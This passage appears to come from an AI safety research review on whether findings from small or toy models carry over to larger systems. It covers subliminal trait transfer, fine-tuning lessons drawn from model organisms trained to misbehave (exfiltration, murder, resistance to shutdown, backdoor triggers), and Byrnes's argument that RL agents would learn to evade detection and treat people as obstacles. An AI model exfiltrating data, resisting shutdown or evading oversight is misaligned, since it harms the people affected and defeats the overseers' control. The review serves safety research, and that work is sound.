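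In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) used their own version of the experiment to test whether the starting point matters. The student reached 75.2% when it shared the teacher's initial weights and 9.5% when it didn't. Subliminal learning in the digit network therefore needs a shared starting point but no pretraining.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that language models have the same requirement. The teacher and student must share the internal structures that link a trait to the teacher's outputs. If training on similar data doesn't produce those structures, the two models have to start out alike. On this view, a developer could avoid the problem by taking training data only from unrelated models.

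That would be unsafe. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, fine-tuned small Pythia models to favour a particular animal and had them write sequences of numbers. They then trained other Pythia models on the numbers and measured how likely these students were to name the animal. Control students trained on numbers from a model without the preference. The table shows how many students exceeded every control, and the median increase in the animal's probability among those students:

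| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

Even the bottom row is far above chance. In it, 5,010 students exceeded every control, and chance would rarely produce more than 586. A shared start makes the effect much stronger in Pythia but isn't necessary. In OLMo models, sharing only the initial weights was no better than sharing only the pretraining data. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's language ability. When students learned from the teacher's next-token probabilities instead of its numbers, identical models had no consistent advantage.

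Tang and colleagues also used these next-token probabilities to compare checkpoints. Teachers from step 2,000 of pretraining could pass their preference on to students from later checkpoints, but students from step 2,000 picked up almost nothing from later teachers, even though those teachers had stronger preferences. A student's ability to acquire the preference therefore depends on pretraining. Perhaps pretraining gives models with different initial weights enough common internal structure to replace the shared initial weights that the digit network needs, but the experiments don't test this.

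The mechanism may also differ between language models and the digit network. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) explains the effect in language models as the student learning something close to a steering vector. To test this on digits, the researchers trained only the student's *biases*, the constants a network adds to its activations. Accuracy stayed near 10%, so the explanation doesn't fit the digit network.

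Small language models are also an imperfect guide. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones, keeping only how often each number occurred. This preserved 40–92% of the effect in Pythia but only 5–36% in OLMo models with a billion weights. In earlier studies of larger, instruction-trained models, shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect.

### Fine-tuning lessons across pretrained models

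de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested whether lessons about supervised fine-tuning (SFT) carry over between three research areas. One is alignment training. Another uses *model organisms*, models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the behaviour. In the third, "toy model" means a simple behaviour that is easy to train and measure. The toy networks themselves were pretrained Qwen models with 4 billion weights, so the study says nothing about networks without pretraining.

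All three lessons they tested carried over, but each had complications. One came from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, which found that models generalize better when training explains the reasons for a behaviour. The toy version trained a model to put its final answers to mathematics questions in a box. On other kinds of question, the model boxed its answer 10.3% of the time. When each training answer also stated that the model always boxes its final answer, the rate rose to 94.5%.

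The explanation was only part of the cause. A neutral sentence that didn't mention boxes raised the rate to 62.5%, and de la Fuente and Conmy can't explain why. Other neutral sentences had smaller effects. In two richer tests, on concern for animals and resistance to being shut down, fuller reasoning also strengthened the behaviour. But the comparison answers in those tests still contained practical reasons, so they can't show what happens without any reasons.

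Work on model organisms also found that training a model on text written by a different model can damage its abilities. In the toy tests, a Qwen model kept more of its accuracy on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, when it had rewritten the training answers itself than when GPT-4.1 had, but GPT-4.1's versions taught the target behaviour more strongly. The choice of rewriter made no clear difference on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and accuracy on mathematics problems fell about equally in both cases.

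The researchers then applied the lesson to a larger model, Qwen3-32B. They trained it on answers by Claude that reflected a philosophy of impermanence, which was meant to reduce self-interested misbehaviour. Misbehaviour here is the average rate of murder and exfiltration (secretly copying information out) in fictional scenarios. All figures are percentages:

| Training | GPQA accuracy | Misbehaviour |
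|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 40–46 |
| Claude's answers only | 48 | about 2 |
| Claude's answers mixed with Qwen's own answers to ordinary questions | 69 | 4 |
| Claude's answers first, Qwen's own afterwards | 71 | 41 |

Mixing in the model's own answers from the start preserved its ability and the better behaviour. Adding them afterwards restored the ability but erased the better behaviour, although that result comes from a separate earlier run.

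Later harmless training can wipe out what a model has learned. De la Fuente and Conmy continued training two public versions of Qwen3-32B on ordinary questions. One had received only alignment fine-tuning, and at its worst point it lost 88% of the improvement in behaviour. The other had trained on documents about the intended values before alignment fine-tuning, and it lost 39%. Each figure comes from a single run.

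These results support using small pretrained models to find problems, and remedies that need few resources, before trying the remedies on larger models. The results don't show whether the same experiments would work on a network that had learned only to box answers.

### Small models released by frontier labs

Outside researchers can't easily make a small version of a leading proprietary model, because they have neither its weights nor its pretraining data. A public model of similar size may be a poor substitute, since reward models built on Gemma and Llama kept different biases even after identical preference training.

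Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models*, propose legally requiring any company that deploys a frontier model to release a small analog of it within one to three months. The analog would have 0.5–5% as many weights, train on the same data with the same objectives, and then learn from the larger model's outputs (*distillation*). Researchers could study it freely and apply what they learned to the larger model.

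The strongest evidence for the proposal comes from experiments with steering vectors. One experiment adapted a vector from a Qwen model with half a billion weights to a Llama model with 3 billion, where it cut the rate at which a planted trigger phrase set off bad behaviour from nearly 100% to under 5%. Another moved vectors from Llama models with 1 or 3 billion weights to one with 8 billion. The larger models were three to eight times the size of the smaller ones, whereas a frontier model would be 20 to 200 times the size of its analog. The proposal's four authors all work at the company Martian, and one of them led the Qwen experiment.

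Upadhyay and colleagues' account of weak-to-strong training is unreliable. They write that Burns and colleagues used labels from the 124-million-weight GPT-2 to recover over 90% of GPT-4's performance on three standard benchmarks. But in Burns and colleagues' paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the supervisors for the language tasks came from the GPT-4 family, and ordinary fine-tuning recovered only about a tenth of the gap on human preferences.

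The cost estimate also looks too low. Upadhyay and colleagues put an analog with 8 billion weights at about $93,000, including 5,700 GPU-hours to train it from scratch. At 400 trillion operations per second, a good rate for the Nvidia H100 chip, 5,700 GPU-hours is enough to process about 170 billion tokens. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion. An analog trained on all of a frontier model's data would therefore cost millions of dollars. That would still be a small part of a frontier budget, but a company that spent only $93,000 would release a model with much narrower pretraining than the original.

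Distillation may not pass on every trait that safety researchers want to find. In Tang and colleagues' experiments with next-token probabilities, the smallest Pythia model passed its animal preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion weights but acquired little from any of them. An analog relies on transfer from a large teacher to a small student, so it could show fewer of these traits than the model it represents. It would also learn directly from the same pretraining text, which might make up for some of the loss.

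Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that some behaviour may appear only in large models. Their list of required releases includes weights, documentation and training scripts, but not pretraining checkpoints. Adding those would take little effort and let outsiders see when a method starts to work.

### Systems trained mainly by reinforcement learning

If the system of interest will learn mainly by reinforcement learning from random weights, a toy model without pretraining is a closer match than a pretrained language model, and results from language models may not carry over.

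The London company Ineffable Intelligence is pursuing systems of roughly this kind. Its leader, David Silver, led the work on DeepMind's AlphaGo. *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026) describes the company as an "anti-LLM" developer that wants to build "superlearners" with reinforcement learning. It is valued at $5 billion and hopes to reach superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026). Of those systems, AlphaZero learned without human games, but the original AlphaGo first learned to imitate human players. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has also started a lab to build AI that learns in real time (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*).

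#### Byrnes's argument

Steven Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that alignment would be much harder for brain-like AI than for language models. Pretraining turns what a language model observes directly into what it does. The model learns to write the words people usually write in a given context, and it picks up habits of helpfulness and honesty from human text in the same way. A reinforcement learning agent that watches people learns facts about them, but this gives it no reason to behave as they do.

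Byrnes illustrates the contribution of pretraining with made-up probabilities for a correct answer to a hard mathematics problem. A language model with random weights would write the proof with probability $10^{-50}$. Pretraining raises this to 0.1%, training on preferences to 1%, and training on checkable rewards to 30%. One can express each improvement in bits, where one bit doubles the probability:

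$$\log_2\frac{10^{-3}}{10^{-50}}\approx156,\qquad \log_2\frac{0.01}{0.001}\approx3.3,\qquad \log_2\frac{0.30}{0.01}\approx4.9 .$$

On these numbers, pretraining supplies about 95% of the total, close to Byrnes's rough figure of 99%. Later training mostly chooses among existing patterns, or in his words puts "a gentle thumb on the scale". In a brain-like agent, reinforcement learning would have to build all the behaviour.

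This affects preference learning in particular. A penalty for moving away from the reference policy keeps a language model competent. The same penalty would prevent an agent that starts with random weights from learning anything useful. Without it, a capable agent would search hard for whatever earns reward. Byrnes expects such an agent to learn to avoid getting caught rather than to avoid doing wrong, and to treat people as obstacles or resources.

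He also doubts that weaker AI systems could supervise such an agent. He imagines one that has spent six months building a company and learning from every decision. A supervisor that hadn't learned the same things couldn't judge a single decision without redoing much of the work, which would be a problem for debate too.

Byrnes thinks the problem may be solvable. He believes people care about others partly because of innate rewards in the brain, and he is trying to work out how to write a comparable reward function for AI. He also warns that language models will lose the benefit of imitation if companies train them ever more heavily with reinforcement learning.

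#### Replies and evidence

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied to Byrnes that most of the techniques he works on should transfer. He named training on human feedback, interpretability, and control (limiting the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned). He agreed that language models and game-playing agents can differ a lot in how hard they are to align. But he thinks that if developers return to methods like those of DeepMind's MuZero, which learned games by reinforcement learning and planning, they would probably build language models into the system.

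The evidence from small agents supports Greenblatt most clearly on interpretability. Sparse autoencoders worked on networks trained only on chess, and steering worked on the maze agent, though not for general traits.

The evidence on human feedback is mixed. It has worked from random weights on robots and Atari games, but some of Ibarz and colleagues' agents exploited frozen reward models, much as Byrnes would predict. Continuing to label new clips fixes this only if people can see what is wrong with a clip, which would be much harder if they couldn't follow the agent's plans.

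Greenblatt's point about combined systems affects the choice of test model. If a reinforcement learning agent used a language model to understand instructions or judge outcomes, the language model would have pretrained features even if the part that chose actions didn't. Researchers would then need a toy model with the same division, such as a small policy that starts from random weights and learns from a pretrained judge.

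A small agent trained from scratch also differs from the systems Byrnes worries about, which he thinks today's reinforcement learning algorithms are too weak to produce. A weak agent with a badly chosen reward usually does something harmless, like the program that paused Tetris forever to avoid losing. A small agent's weights also usually stay fixed after training, whereas Byrnes expects future agents to keep learning as they work. A safeguard that works on the trained maze agent could therefore fail on an agent that keeps learning.

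The four-version test can be adapted to such a system. The network trained from scratch becomes the main test subject, and the pretrained version becomes a comparison. The random-weight version stays the same. The checkpoints should come from reinforcement learning instead of pretraining, including some from after the agent has moved to new tasks. If a safeguard works only on the pretrained version, it probably relies on something the network learned from human data, which an agent trained without that data may lack.
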